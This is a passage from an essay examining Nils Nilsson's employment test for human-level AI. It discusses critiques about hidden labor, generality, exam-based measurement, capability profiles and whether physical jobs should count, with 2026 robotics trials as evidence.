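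The title "accounting clerk" now covers harder work than it did in 1980, because software removed the easy part. If evaluators keep the title and update the duties, machines have to meet a rising standard, and the share of jobs they can do may stay flat even as they take over more work. In 2009 Nilsson tied his test to what employers "now" pay people to do, which would solve the problem only if someone also recorded the duties at that time.

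The same task can also matter more in one job than in another. Autor and Thompson point out that proofreading is an inexpert task for a professor but an expert one for an editorial assistant. Proofreader is one of the 22 job titles in Nilsson's sample, and a machine that did this work would get the same credit whether it mainly threatened assistants' jobs or mainly saved professors time.

Autor and Thompson also consider what would happen if machines did every task better, faster and more cheaply than people. Labor would no longer be scarce and would lose nearly all its price, in economies where workers now receive roughly 60 percent of the value added. Ford and Hayes's remark about supply would then be true in the economist's sense, which it is not now, since people still pay for human cognition. Autor and Thompson fear that a democracy might not last long if most citizens seemed to be claimants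 rather than contributors. They do not treat this outcome as certain. Few people in 1900 could have imagined today's jobs, and new kinds of expertise may again become valuable, though the people who benefit will often not be those who lost their old work.

### Nilsson on unemployment

Nilsson took these dangers seriously too. In his 2009 manuscript he wrote that society would have to find ways to give its members "a just share of the wealth that machines create". He borrowed the economist Robin Hanson's comparison of machines to a rising sea. The tasks that people do best are on high ground, and the shore moves inland as machines get smarter or cheaper. Machines displace workers from the tasks they take over, but they also raise the value of doing the remaining tasks well. Hanson thought machines might eventually take over every task and push wages below what most people could live on. Even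 then, he thought, a small part of the greatly increased wealth should be enough for people to live comfortably.

Nilsson was gloomier in a later magazine essay, *The Future of Work*. He rejected the familiar reassurance that automation creates more jobs than it destroys, writing that "this time really is different". New jobs would appear, but machines would be able to do many of those too. He expected lasting unemployment, especially among people with little skill or education. Governments could employ some of them to rebuild roads and schools, until machines could do those jobs too. The country would be much richer, and the question was who would get the goods. In 1984 he had argued that people should on the whole welcome a reduced need for labor. Now he also worried about unrest and about what the unemployed would do with their time.

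The essay also predicts that businesses "will not hesitate" to substitute cheaper machines for people. That may have been right, but the employment test was designed to exclude this prediction, so a high score would not confirm it.

He never suggested that researchers should choose a different goal. His remedies were political and included a negative income tax, shorter workweeks, and stock ownership by all citizens, who would collect dividends from the machines. Stock ownership partly answers Brynjolfsson, because a shareholder has a legal claim and doesn't depend wholly on the owners' generosity. Autor and Thompson make a very similar proposal, to give every person a stake in productive assets from birth, because they argue that a basic income would need continuous political support. Ownership also needs some political support, since courts and legislatures have to protect it.

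Autor and Thompson are less hopeful than Nilsson about what abundance does by itself. Nilsson ended his history of AI by looking forward to the tools Aristotle imagined, which would do their work when told to. Autor and Thompson quote Aristotle's remark that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would not want slaves. They point out that more than 150 years passed between the invention of the power loom and the nominal abolition of slavery.

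### Work that is not on the list

In *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) objects that Nilsson's employment test considers only paid and recognized jobs. It leaves out unpaid work, such as housework, and the small services people perform online without thinking of them as work. For example, someone who identifies objects in pictures to prove that she isn't a robot may also be supplying training data for a driverless car. The test also leaves out much of the human labor behind AI systems, such as the work of data annotators in India and content moderators in Kenya.

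This objection concerns the measurement and applies whether or not full automation is desirable. For unpaid work, it weakens the test only to a limited extent. Nilsson's sample includes a housekeeping cleaner and a home health aide, and a machine that could do those jobs could do much of the same work in a family home. Parents and friends do other things that have no close paid equivalent, and a full score would be little evidence that a machine could do them.

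Annotators are a different case because they are paid, however badly, and Nilsson's rule covers every kind of paid job. If the catalog omits them, that is a flaw in the catalog that its compilers could fix.

Casilli also argues that every occupation includes inconspicuous work. A lawyer files papers as well as appearing in court, and a courier maintains a bicycle as well as delivering meals. He says that studies that split jobs into tasks tend to record the visible ones, and therefore exaggerate how easily machines could take over the whole job. This is a fair warning against scoring machines on written job descriptions, but it applies less to a trial in a real workplace, where an employer would soon notice if tasks like filing were not done.

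The most serious problem is that a machine may appear to do a job that hidden people are partly doing. Casilli cites other scholars' terms for this, "fauxtomation" and "heteromation". Nilsson's rule requires that machines perform the job, but he did not say how to check. A sensible check would separate the labor of training a system from the labor of running it. Training should not count against the machine, because human workers also learn from other people, and we don't say that a nurse's teachers are doing her job. But if a remote worker steps in whenever a robot receptionist can't handle a request, the hotel has moved some of the work to a person elsewhere, and the robot should not get full credit.

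Casilli goes further and suggests that complete automation may be unattainable, because systems trained on old data will always need people to supply new examples as the world changes. But if a few hundred annotators could keep a system up to date while it did the work of a million receptionists, machines would be doing nearly all of that job even though they still needed some human input. Judging the claim would require knowing how many hours of human labor go into each hour of the machine's work, and whether that number is falling.

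## The view that doing jobs does not prove general intelligence

Even if machines did every job on Nilsson's list without help from hidden workers, many critics would still deny that anyone had built human-level AI. The machines might be thousands of narrow devices, each able to do only its own job.

### The missing converse

Nilsson treated the ability to do people's jobs as a necessary condition of human-level AI. If machines can't do most paid tasks, nobody has built human-level AI, but machines that can do them may still fall short of it. Similarly, a good surgeon must be able to tie knots, but that skill alone doesn't make someone a surgeon. Passing the test would prove that human-level AI exists only if the ability were also a sufficient condition, and Nilsson gave no argument that it is.

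The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describes Turing's game as a sufficient but not necessary condition for thinking. By contrast, if Nilsson was right, machines that fail the employment test are below human level, but those that pass may be too. A low score is therefore better evidence than a high one. This hardly mattered in 2005, because no machine would have scored high in an honest assessment.

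If 1,500 engineering teams each built a machine to do a different one of 1,500 jobs, the machines together would score 100 percent on the employment test, but each alone would score less than a tenth of a percent. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote MIRI's 2013 essay on the meaning of general intelligence, imagined a milder case called a "Kludge AI". Researchers would combine the best narrow programs of the day into one system, as Google's head of research was then suggesting. This system would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few.

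Muehlhauser admitted that most people are also terrible or mediocre at most tasks. He expected the Kludge AI to get better at many tasks at once if it had more hardware, much as people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But he denied that it would have general intelligence, because it might be unable to apply what it learned in one field to another, or to handle a problem its builders had not prepared it for.

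AI researchers disagree about whether building a system with broad scope and a strong ability to generalize is a different kind of work from building narrow ones. Whether a collection of narrow machines could ever get far up Nilsson's scale depends on the answer. Goertzel believes the work is different, a claim he calls the core AGI hypothesis. Most researchers at the conferences on artificial general intelligence that began in 2006 have accepted some version of it. People who came to the subject after the success of deep neural networks tend to expect that improving existing systems step by step will be enough. If Goertzel is right, narrow machines could raise the share of jobs machines can do for years without bringing anyone closer to general intelligence. Nilsson's advice against special-purpose systems suggests that he leaned toward Goertzel's view.

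### Why these problems?

Wang's own objection is more basic. He classifies definitions of AI by what has to be similar between a computer and a person, and he describes both as a series of inputs, internal states and actions. Someone who wants to simulate the brain needs all three to match. Someone who wants to win Turing's game needs only the inputs and actions to match. Wang puts the employment test in a third group, which he calls "Capability-AI", where a match on particular problems is enough:

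computer's input ≈ person's input, and computer's action ≈ person's action, at some moment for each.

Judging a machine only by the problems it solves leaves out how it reached its answers and what it could do with a different problem. Its intelligence is then just the set of problems it can solve, and Wang asks which problems should count. He quotes Nilsson's employment test and grants that the jobs in it have practical value, but he sees no reason why they should require intelligence when other problems don't.

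Wang rejects two answers to the question of which problems require intelligence. The first is that every problem requires some, which makes AI another name for automation. The second is that only problems no computer can yet solve require it. Each success then removes a problem from the set, so AI is always whatever nobody has done yet. Wang adds that ordinary speakers don't count every effective method as intelligent. A program that tries every possibility may solve a problem perfectly without seeming clever to anyone.

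The joke doesn't apply to Nilsson's score, because a job stays on the list after a machine has learned to do it. Nilsson chose jobs because people do them. That is a reason to think the list is broad, but Wang doesn't accept breadth as intelligence. He defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has finite powers, must handle new tasks under time pressure whenever they arrive, and can't restrict what those tasks will be about. Wang considers the opposite of intelligence to be a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or an ordinary computation.

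Wang also says that in stable surroundings a system with fixed abilities is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one. An employer filling a stable job would therefore often do better to buy the unintelligent machine, and that purchase would raise Nilsson's score.

But many jobs on the list are not stable. A hotel receptionist has limited attention, guests arrive while the telephone is ringing, and eventually someone asks for something no guest has wanted before. Wang's three conditions fit this job rather well. A machine doing it for a year in a real hotel could hardly manage with a fixed set of responses. His objection is therefore strong for jobs that engineers can reduce to a routine and weak for the rest, as long as the evaluators test the real job rather than a simplified version.

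*Testing System Intelligence* (2023) takes the opposite view from Wang's and makes intelligence relative to a task. Its "replacement test" compares agents by whether one can successfully replace another in a given task. By this standard, a narrow machine is intelligent at its own work. This avoids Wang's question about which problems matter, but it also makes success at many jobs no evidence of general intelligence.

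### Exams written for people

Muehlhauser's version of the employment test relies on vocational exams. Ernest Davis's *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, written for the OECD, explains why such exams could be a poor measure of AI. Examiners design tests to tell people apart or to check whether someone is fit for a task, so they leave out abilities that everyone has. A driving examiner doesn't check whether the candidate can tell a truck from a billboard, but Davis describes a self-driving car that misidentified a truck as a billboard above the road and caused a fatal crash.

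Davis had many such examples from around 2020. A program might answer a school science question about the particles in a melting block of iron but fail to answer whether a watermelon can be folded. A champion Go program could not play on a board with one extra row and column, while a beginner might play a whole game there without noticing the difference. Later language models can answer the watermelon question, so these examples are out of date, but the reasoning behind them doesn't depend on any particular weakness. When a person passes an exam, the examiner infers that she can do the rest of the job because these abilities tend to go together in people, but they may not go together in a machine.

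One of his cases shows how a good score can mislead even when nobody cheats. Researchers tested whether programs could tell if the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The programs did well, but it later turned out that a program could often get the answer from the second sentence alone, because the people hired to write the sentences had used a few simple tricks. To write a contradiction, for instance, they often just added a negative word.

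This counts more against Muehlhauser's version than Nilsson's, because Nilsson wanted to know whether a machine could do the job and didn't mention exams. Practical trials would reduce the problem. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman, also writing for the OECD, reports that the most successful tests of job competence required people to give hands-on demonstrations of their skill, and suggests that similar tests could compare people with AI systems and robots. Such trials would have to be long, since a machine's worst errors, Davis warns, may be rare enough to escape notice in controlled testing and then cause a disaster in use.

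He also observes that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what people did, so he thinks that measuring a machine's human-level abilities may be irrelevant to predicting whether it will replace workers. For example, toll collectors used to take coins and give change. On many roads an antenna now reads a tag on the windshield and the driver never stops. It is fair to say that a machine can do the job, but nobody would take this as a sign of intelligence, because the clever part was done by the highway engineers who redesigned the road.

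An economist could ignore whether a job or workplace had been changed to suit the machine, but someone who wanted evidence of intelligence would have to give separate credit for jobs that a machine can take over unchanged, in a workplace built for people. Nilsson's 1996 challenge already required the robot to work in an ordinary office building.

### Measuring abilities instead of tasks

In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, José Hernández-Orallo argues that evaluators should stop using tasks as the unit of measurement. He distinguishes skills, such as programming or playing the guitar, from the abilities that let someone acquire them, such as spatial or verbal ability. Success at one task is a poor guide to success at others. Computers reached superhuman strength at chess in the late 1990s but took about twenty more years to match people at Go, with completely different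 methods. Robots have long vacuumed floors, but when Hernández-Orallo wrote, none could properly clean a table covered with objects.

He and Karina Vold drew up a list of 14 abilities from psychology, the study of animals, and AI. The list includes memory, navigation, planning, understanding what others believe and want, and judging the limits of one's own competence. They treated two abilities as separate if some system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Lists based only on human test results can't reliably make this distinction, because two different abilities may look like one if people who have the first usually have the second.

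According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, experts first rated how well AI could perform 13 occupational tasks. In September 2022 they rated the same tasks again, this time by the capabilities each task required. The organizers expected this to help the experts look past the details of a particular workplace.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) have turned the idea into a working method in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They explain it with the example of a high jumper. If you know that she can clear two meters, you can predict how she will do at any height, but knowing that she cleared 85 percent of her attempts is little help unless you also know how high the bar was.

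To find the height of the bar, they had two language models rate nearly 20,000 questions from existing AI tests by how much each demanded of 18 mental capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The two raters could not agree about two of the capabilities, so the researchers dropped those and grouped the other 16 into eight. From each AI system's pattern of right and wrong answers they then estimated its level on each of the eight. Separately, 410 employees in six kinds of work chose the activities that mattered most in their jobs. For each activity they designed an imaginary robot helper by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. A system's suitability for an activity is a weighted average of its levels:

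suitability = (level₁)^w₁ × (level₂)^w₂ × … × (levelₙ)^wₙ,

where the weights w come from the employees' points and add up to 1.

The six systems came from Google and OpenAI and were not the strongest models of late 2026. They had similar profiles. All were best at factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and worst at reasoning about objects and how to use them. Performance varied more between capabilities than between systems. The employees agreed more than one might expect, giving most of their points to planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures, whatever the activity.

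The employees' agreement is mildly encouraging for Nilsson. If most work depends on the same few capabilities, then a machine that has them should be able to learn many jobs, and the 1,500 job titles on a list have more in common than they seem to. But the evidence comes from people's opinions about their own work, and people may overlook abilities they have never had to think about.

The method can't replace a trial on the job. The formula lets a high level on one capability make up for a low level on another, but someone who converses brilliantly will still be a bad warehouse worker if they lose track of where things are. Prunty and colleagues say that the scores are comparative, don't show whether a system reaches the minimum a task requires, and don't make a pilot unnecessary. They compare the scores to an aptitude assessment, which helps an employer draw up a shortlist but doesn't remove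 the need for a probationary period. They also checked the method only on simulated systems whose capabilities they had set in advance, which shows that the calculation works if its assumptions hold. Finding out whether the profiles predict how well machines work would require testing the machines on the job.

Measuring a machine's abilities is therefore most useful for judging what it could do on tasks nobody has tried it on, since a list of jobs is least useful for this.

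### One machine or many

Goertzel calls Nilsson's conception of general intelligence pragmatic because, he says, it rests on an unstated assumption that people are the generally intelligent system we care about. On that assumption, the best practical way to recognize general intelligence is to compare machines with what people can do, and we should say that an AI system has it once the system makes people obsolete in most of the practical things they do. Wang's definition is one of the four alternatives that Goertzel sets beside this one, and Hernández-Orallo's list of abilities resembles another. To that extent, the two sides disagree about which definition to adopt, and no experiment will settle that.

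Goertzel saw that the pragmatic standard might be easier to meet than his own. In 2023, he thought a language model with a somewhat better grasp of reality, connected to suitable equipment, might come quite close to meeting it. He still considered the language models of that time narrow. They could do a wider range of tasks than any one person, but he thought they were limited to the kinds of task that people had already put on the internet. He pointed out that nobody a century earlier had any idea how to do many of those tasks.

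Requiring a single machine to do all the jobs, as Nilsson's defenders could propose, would not fix the test, because the number of machines is a poor guide to generality. An engineer could load all 1,500 programs onto one computer, connect it to the necessary equipment, and add a small program that reads the job title and starts the right one. The result would ordinarily count as one machine, but it would be no more intelligent than the 1,500 were. Conversely, a general system might use hundreds of specialized programs as tools, as Nilsson wanted his "habile" systems to do.

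Unlike Nilsson's educable system, the engineer's computer can't learn job number 1,501. Evaluators could test for this ability by applying the office robot's year without reprogramming to a list of occupations. After the builders hand over their finished system, the evaluators draw, say, fifty jobs at random from a list the builders have not prepared for. The people who normally train new employees give the system the same instruction, and nobody may rewrite its software. If it learns forty of the fifty jobs to an acceptable standard, that is good evidence that it could learn about four-fifths of the list, and some evidence about jobs that aren't on any list.

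This closes most of the gap in Nilsson's logic. A collection of narrow programs would almost certainly fail, and so would a system that had only memorized the answers to vocational exams. The year's work would also include the open-ended, time-pressured conditions that matter to Wang. Someone who believes that intelligence requires conscious experience would remain unconvinced, but they would object to any behavioral test.

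The result would also be a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who objected to an earlier classification that recognized only "narrow" and "general" systems. They proposed five levels of generality, based on how broad a range of tasks a system has mastered. A system at the top level can perform all human cognitive tasks in every domain. The proportion of unfamiliar jobs a system can learn would be a natural way to distinguish the lower levels.

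### No one can do every job

Other critics complain that the test demands too much. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) begins with an imaginary company that announces a great advance in AI and invites people to try it. When a user asks why the system can't do certain tasks, its makers reply that it is human-level AI, and most people can't do them either. The paper concludes that human-level AI and artificial general intelligence are different things, because humans are not general intelligences.

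The makers can fairly reply that a person would score low on Nilsson's list too. Someone who has trained as a paralegal and once worked as a security guard can do two of the 1,500 jobs, or about 0.13 percent. Wang rejects any definition of intelligence that can't be applied to a normal human being, and by that rule intelligence can't mean a full score.

Muehlhauser's answer allows a person a whole lifetime to train for each exam, so it in effect compares what the machine can learn with what a person could have learned instead. That seems the right comparison, since we call a paralegal intelligent partly because she could have become a geographer.

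Muehlhauser's exams, as he described them, don't measure a machine's ability to learn. A machine that passes them all on the first day might have learned the jobs or had them built in. To tell which, the evaluators would have to record how long it trained, on what, and with how much help. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep neural networks, divide definitions of general intelligence into those about what a system can do and those about what it can learn. They prefer the second kind because it has an obvious measure, how quickly a system adapts to a new task. The first kind requires researchers to test a system on an ever-growing set of tasks.

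However, employers have less reason to care how quickly a machine learns than how quickly a person does. Every new paralegal has to learn the job from the beginning, but a computer's data can be copied to another computer in minutes at almost no cost, as Davis notes, so only one machine has to be trained. A company might therefore accept a system that took ten times as long as a person to learn the work, even though a researcher studying general intelligence would regard it as a slow learner.

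Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that people are general in any meaningful sense. They say that evolution adapted us to a limited range of tasks, and that we don't notice our limits because we can't see what lies beyond them. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history but who is bad at chess by the standard of a modern computer. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that the brain is extremely general, since with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

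Nilsson's test doesn't depend on who is right. People have learned every job on his list, so the test includes no problems beyond human reach. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, a high score means that machines have matched the human range, which is all Nilsson meant by "human-level".

Their case for specialization is a stronger objection to his advice. They argue that a system with limited resources does a task better if it doesn't have to use them on unrelated tasks, and that competition will favor such specialists. Hernández-Orallo expects the opposite, because AI changes the tasks. To be cheaper than human labor, he argues, AI will need general abilities that let it learn new skills faster than people do. Specialists probably have the advantage in jobs that stay the same for years, and general learners in jobs that change quickly. Nilsson's standard also favors general learners, because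 it requires a system only to do each job acceptably, not better than every rival.

### Fitting one system to many workplaces

Miles Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, argued that the effort needed to adapt a system matters as much as what it can do once adapted. Even if engineers could in principle build a system that matched people in any field, it might have little economic importance if experts had to spend a great deal of time adjusting it to each new one. He proposed that, other things being equal, the same performance represents more progress when it takes less human help or less expert help, as when an ordinary user can set up the system instead of a graduate student.

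His example of progress in this sense was a DeepMind program that learned to play a wide range of Atari video games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game. The learning method was the same throughout, but each game had its own trained network, so a network trained on one game could not play another. One could therefore count it as a single educable system or as a few dozen special-purpose ones.

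Brundage also pointed out that a collection of narrow systems may not be able to do even one job. A customer service worker has to see and to talk. Even if one program is impressive at language and another at perception, it may not be possible to combine them into a machine that does her work. He drew on the economist David Autor's observation that employers often bundle services together, as when a waiter brings the food and also chats with the customers. A full score is therefore harder to reach with narrow machines than it first appears, because most jobs require several abilities at once.

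In 2015 these warnings were about systems that hardly existed. General-purpose language models have since made the idea of 1,500 separate machines look dated, at least for office work. Prunty and colleagues could ask the same system questions about medicine, other people's beliefs, and planning, and compare the results, which nobody could have done with Mycin.

Such a model still has to be fitted to a workplace. Someone has to give it access to the company's records, explain the company's rules, and decide which of its actions a person must approve. Employers do some of this for any new employee, such as giving a receptionist a password and a list of room rates, so it would be unfair to count that part against the machine. Other work has no human equivalent, such as writing software to catch errors that no person would make. Prunty and colleagues note that business leaders consistently name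 reliability as a major barrier to using AI, often ahead of cost, and suggest that the main problem is unpredictable failures. A company can design safeguards against mistakes it can foresee, but if it can't foresee them, it may have to check everything, which uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

The share of jobs machines can do doesn't measure how much work it took to fit a system to each job. Neither does a score on a benchmark of occupational work, unless the amount of fitting is reported with it. Suppose one system takes six engineers three months to install at each hotel, and another learns the front desk in a week from the person who already works there. Both can do the receptionist's job, so each adds one title to Nilsson's count, but only the second has shown that it could probably learn the lodging manager's job next.

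## Whether physical work and work with people should count

A system that had learned a hotel's front-desk job in a week still could not clean the rooms without robotic arms. Nilsson listed both jobs and didn't treat them differently. Many later definitions of general intelligence leave out physical work. Jobs that involve dealing with people raise a different doubt, because a customer may want a human however good the machine is. How much either doubt matters depends partly on how many jobs it affects.

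### Sorting the 22 jobs

One can group Nilsson's sample of 22 job titles fairly easily by asking what would get a worker fired. A job is mainly physical if someone who was good with their hands and barely adequate at everything else would keep it. Dishwashing is mainly physical by this test, but proofreading is not, since a clumsy proofreader could keep the job. A job is a mixture if failing at either of two things would end it. A home health aide, for example, could be fired either for dropping patients or for frightening them.

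It also helps to ask which jobs a program without a body could attempt if it had a screen, a camera, a microphone, a telephone and an internet connection. A job is out of its reach if the ordinary duties include moving things or accompanying people, and the program could not pass those duties to a colleague without giving up most of the job. For example, a program could attempt a lodging manager's job, because it could send someone else to look at a leaking ceiling, but not a library assistant's, because shelving books is too much of the job to hand over.

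| Main demand | Needs a body | Could be attempted without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and movement | Dishwasher; engine and other machine assembler; farm, greenhouse or nursery worker; hand packer and packager; maid and housekeeping cleaner; roofer's helper; small engine repairer | None |
| Dealing with people | Retail salesperson; tour guide and escort | Marriage and family counselor; receptionist |
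| Desk work | None | Computer programmer; financial examiner; geographer; paralegal; proofreader |
| Mixture | Home health aide; library assistant; security guard | Lodging manager; meeting and convention planner; procurement and sales engineer |

By this sorting, a program without a body could not attempt 12 of the 22 jobs, so it could score at most 45 percent.

Some of the placements are debatable. A receptionist may have to sign for parcels, a convention planner usually has to be in the hall on the day, and a lodging manager may want to inspect a ceiling in person. If those three jobs need a body, a machine without one couldn't do 15 of the 22. But a shop can sell online, a phone can guide a tourist, and a guard can watch cameras from another city. If those three jobs don't need a body, the number falls to nine. So the proportion is between roughly two-fifths and two-thirds of the sample.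 Nilsson picked the sample himself, and the full catalog of more than 1,500 titles might give a different figure.

Work with people is almost as common. It is the main demand of four jobs and an essential part of all six mixed jobs. If the test left out both physical and social work, only the five desk jobs would remain.

### The case for counting physical jobs

Nilsson's own reason was that humans do all of those things. A test of human-level ability that omits more than half of a fair sample of human work needs some justification.

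J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about Nilsson's test for the Foresight Institute, treated physical skill as an ordinary part of intelligence. He called Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a house it has never entered, a special case of Nilsson's test and a test of competence with tools. In the institute's *AI: how close are we?*, written around 2010, he described intelligence as a set of skills, from pouring coffee to solving integrals, together with the ability to recognize which skill a situation calls for, plan with skills, and learn new ones. Making coffee in a strange kitchen requires many of these abilities. Hall doubted that any robot of the time could come close to passing the coffee test. He expected usable robots in about ten years and skillful ones ten years after that.

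Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose list of childlike abilities Nilsson later borrowed, also chose occupations as goals. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, he proposed two jobs as a much broader replacement for Turing's test. In the first, a robot would look after an elderly person at home for ten or twenty years. In the second, a planner without a body would design a complicated workplace, such as a hospital's dialysis ward, as though nobody had ever built one. Brooks thought most human occupations were about equally subtle, so he could just as well have picked others.

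The physical part of the care robot's job is hard to separate from the rest. The robot has to tidy up, and must treat a used tissue on the floor differently from a sock. It has to help the man in and out of bed and, eventually, on and off the toilet. Holding up a frail and unsteady person is easier if he and the robot can talk, but the man's speech will become less organized over the years, and the robot will have to work out what he means by "the red thing over there". It must also judge when making him do something for himself is good for him and when it is unkind. If it notices that his pajamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children, it has to decide whether to keep the secret.

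Home health aide is one of the jobs on Nilsson's list, and it involves much of this. Excluding the job from the test because it needs a body would also exclude the judgment about the secret, which is not physical work.

Brooks's second goal, by contrast, was a planner that would exist only on distant computers, and he was still willing to call it an example of artificial general intelligence. He insisted, though, that it would need a firm grasp of what it is like to be human and of how the physical world works, since it would have to predict how patients and nurses would move around the ward.

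### The case for leaving them out

A lawyer who becomes paralyzed does not become less intelligent, although she can no longer work as a roofer's helper. A program without a body seems to be in a similar position. If it can't wash a dish because it has no hands, that failure tells us nothing about its intelligence.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) took roughly this position in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, the best-known attempt to grade progress toward general intelligence. They classify systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "Competent" general system, for instance, must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. The tasks must be cognitive, meaning non-physical, and they include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In the group's view, being able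 to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite.

Their fairly brief reasons were that most existing definitions already focused on non-physical tasks and that robots seemed to be lagging behind. They conceded that a system might need a body to learn enough about the world to do some cognitive tasks well. Even then, the body would be a means of becoming intelligent, and the test could still include only non-physical tasks.

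*A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves out motor skills and the sense of touch in order to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". This is a better reason for excluding physical work from a measure of human-level ability than the fact that robots lag behind, which would equally justify excluding anything else that machines do badly. The paper also distinguishes human-level AI, which has the abilities of a well-educated individual, from "economy-level" AI, which has the know-how of a whole workforce. By that distinction, Nilsson's list tests for economy-level AI.

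*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that treating mental tasks as more important than physical ones is a value judgment, and that physical tasks are no harder to define and score than others. This is true of dishwashing, since it is easier to tell whether a plate is clean than whether a legal memo is good.

People can also exclude physical work without saying so. OpenAI's charter defines general intelligence as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which seems to include building and cleaning. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, and infer that it probably did not mean to include physical work. Readers told that machines can do most work should ask whether that includes physical jobs such as roofing.

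The boundary between cognitive and physical abilities has moved. In 2026 another Google DeepMind group, including several people who had worked on the levels, listed ten mental faculties that a general system should have (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). They put control of a body or robotic limbs under "generation", along with writing and speech. They left touch and smell out of the first version, though they acknowledged that both would help a machine that cooks. Since the list treats controlling an arm as a cognitive ability, the remaining disagreement is mostly about the physical hardware.

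### Separating the arm from its control

A practical way to tell whether a robot fails at a job because of its body or its intelligence is to have a person operate it by remote control, seeing only what its cameras show. If the person can do the job, the robot's body is good enough, and the failure comes from the software that otherwise controls it.

Companies already use people in this way to produce training data. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee. The robot's hands can evidently pour coffee when a person controls them. The coffee test also requires searching a stranger's cupboards, which Flores isn't doing but presumably knows how to do.

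Simulations provide similar evidence, since a simulated robot has no motors to wear out. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in words. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand what was around them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke mistakes, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such things would happen in a real home. But the robot's body worked, and the models apparently went wrong because they misunderstood their surroundings.

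This weakens the comparison with the paralyzed lawyer. She knows what a knife looks like on a kitchen counter and why a toddler should not have it, and she would use that knowledge at once if someone gave her a robot to control. A program that writes sensibly about kitchens may not be able to do the same, and this could go unnoticed while the program has no body.

General ability also seems to help with physical work. Bhamidipaty and colleagues report that Astra, a general-purpose model, has beaten the best models built specially for robots at handling objects. That would be surprising if skill with objects had little to do with the rest of intelligence.

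The remote-control check would justifiably exclude a few physical jobs from the test. If even an expert operator could not use any existing robot to carry shingles up a ladder, then the job of roofer's helper currently tests motors and batteries rather than AI. Evaluators could set that job aside until better robots exist. They should not exclude the dishwasher's job merely because the program they are testing has no robotic hands.

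### What robots could do in 2026

Robots are most reliable in warehouses. In February, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence for the research group Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. For each of a set of concrete tasks, they looked for the best robot of any shape and asked how reliable, fast and costly it was, and whether it could cope with new objects and places. They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or have a human operator, which rules out most robots now in factories.

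They placed each task on a scale that runs from early research to production use:

| Task | Nearest job in Nilsson's sample | Evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing varied goods | Hand packer and packager | Over 99 percent reliable, according to roboticists they interviewed | Production use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Hand packer and packager | About 95 percent accurate over an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed | Validated in the laboratory |
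| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Machine assembler | Robots have plugged in accessible cables; none has tried the full task | Significant limits |
| Assembling unfamiliar flat-pack furniture | Machine assembler | One robot positions planks while a person drives the screws | Early research |

Amazon's Vulcan, one of the robots in the first row, takes goods from shelves and puts them into compartments at close to human speed. It can handle a bag of candy without crushing it, and it calls a person in the rare cases when it can't manage an item. It is a fixed arm in an area closed to people. Boston Dynamics' Stretch apparently unloads heavy boxes faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

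These robots do a large part of some packers' work. The company helps them by arranging the warehouse around them, much as toll-collecting machines were helped. Rivière and Denain found that coping with new objects and surroundings was the main obstacle almost everywhere else. Speed was a smaller obstacle. Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, but a robot can work twenty hours a day, and slowness matters little for chores such as folding laundry while people are out.

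Homes are harder because nobody arranges them for a machine. The most informative recent trial took place in September 2026, when Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, rented 30 homes near San Francisco. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), called work in unseen places the holy grail of robotics. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn set out the rules in *Figure Rented 30 Homes*. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. It had learned these chores elsewhere, but the company had collected no data in the 30 homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. To pass the tidying test, it had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. A partly made bed earned no credit, and the robot failed if a person stepped in even once for safety.

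The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to Ifeng's *Figure Sends Its Robot into Strangers' Homes* (2026). A comparison version of the software succeeded 9 percent of the time. It ran on the same robot and had the same training in the three chores, but lacked the earlier training on a huge collection of recordings of people's daily lives. The judges did not know which version they were watching.

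The robot's arms and cameras stayed the same, so the improvement from 9 percent to 56 percent came entirely from what the software had learned. That improvement also carried over to new rooms and objects. This is strong evidence of the general ability that some critics want a test to reveal, and it suggests that physical work can measure intelligence.

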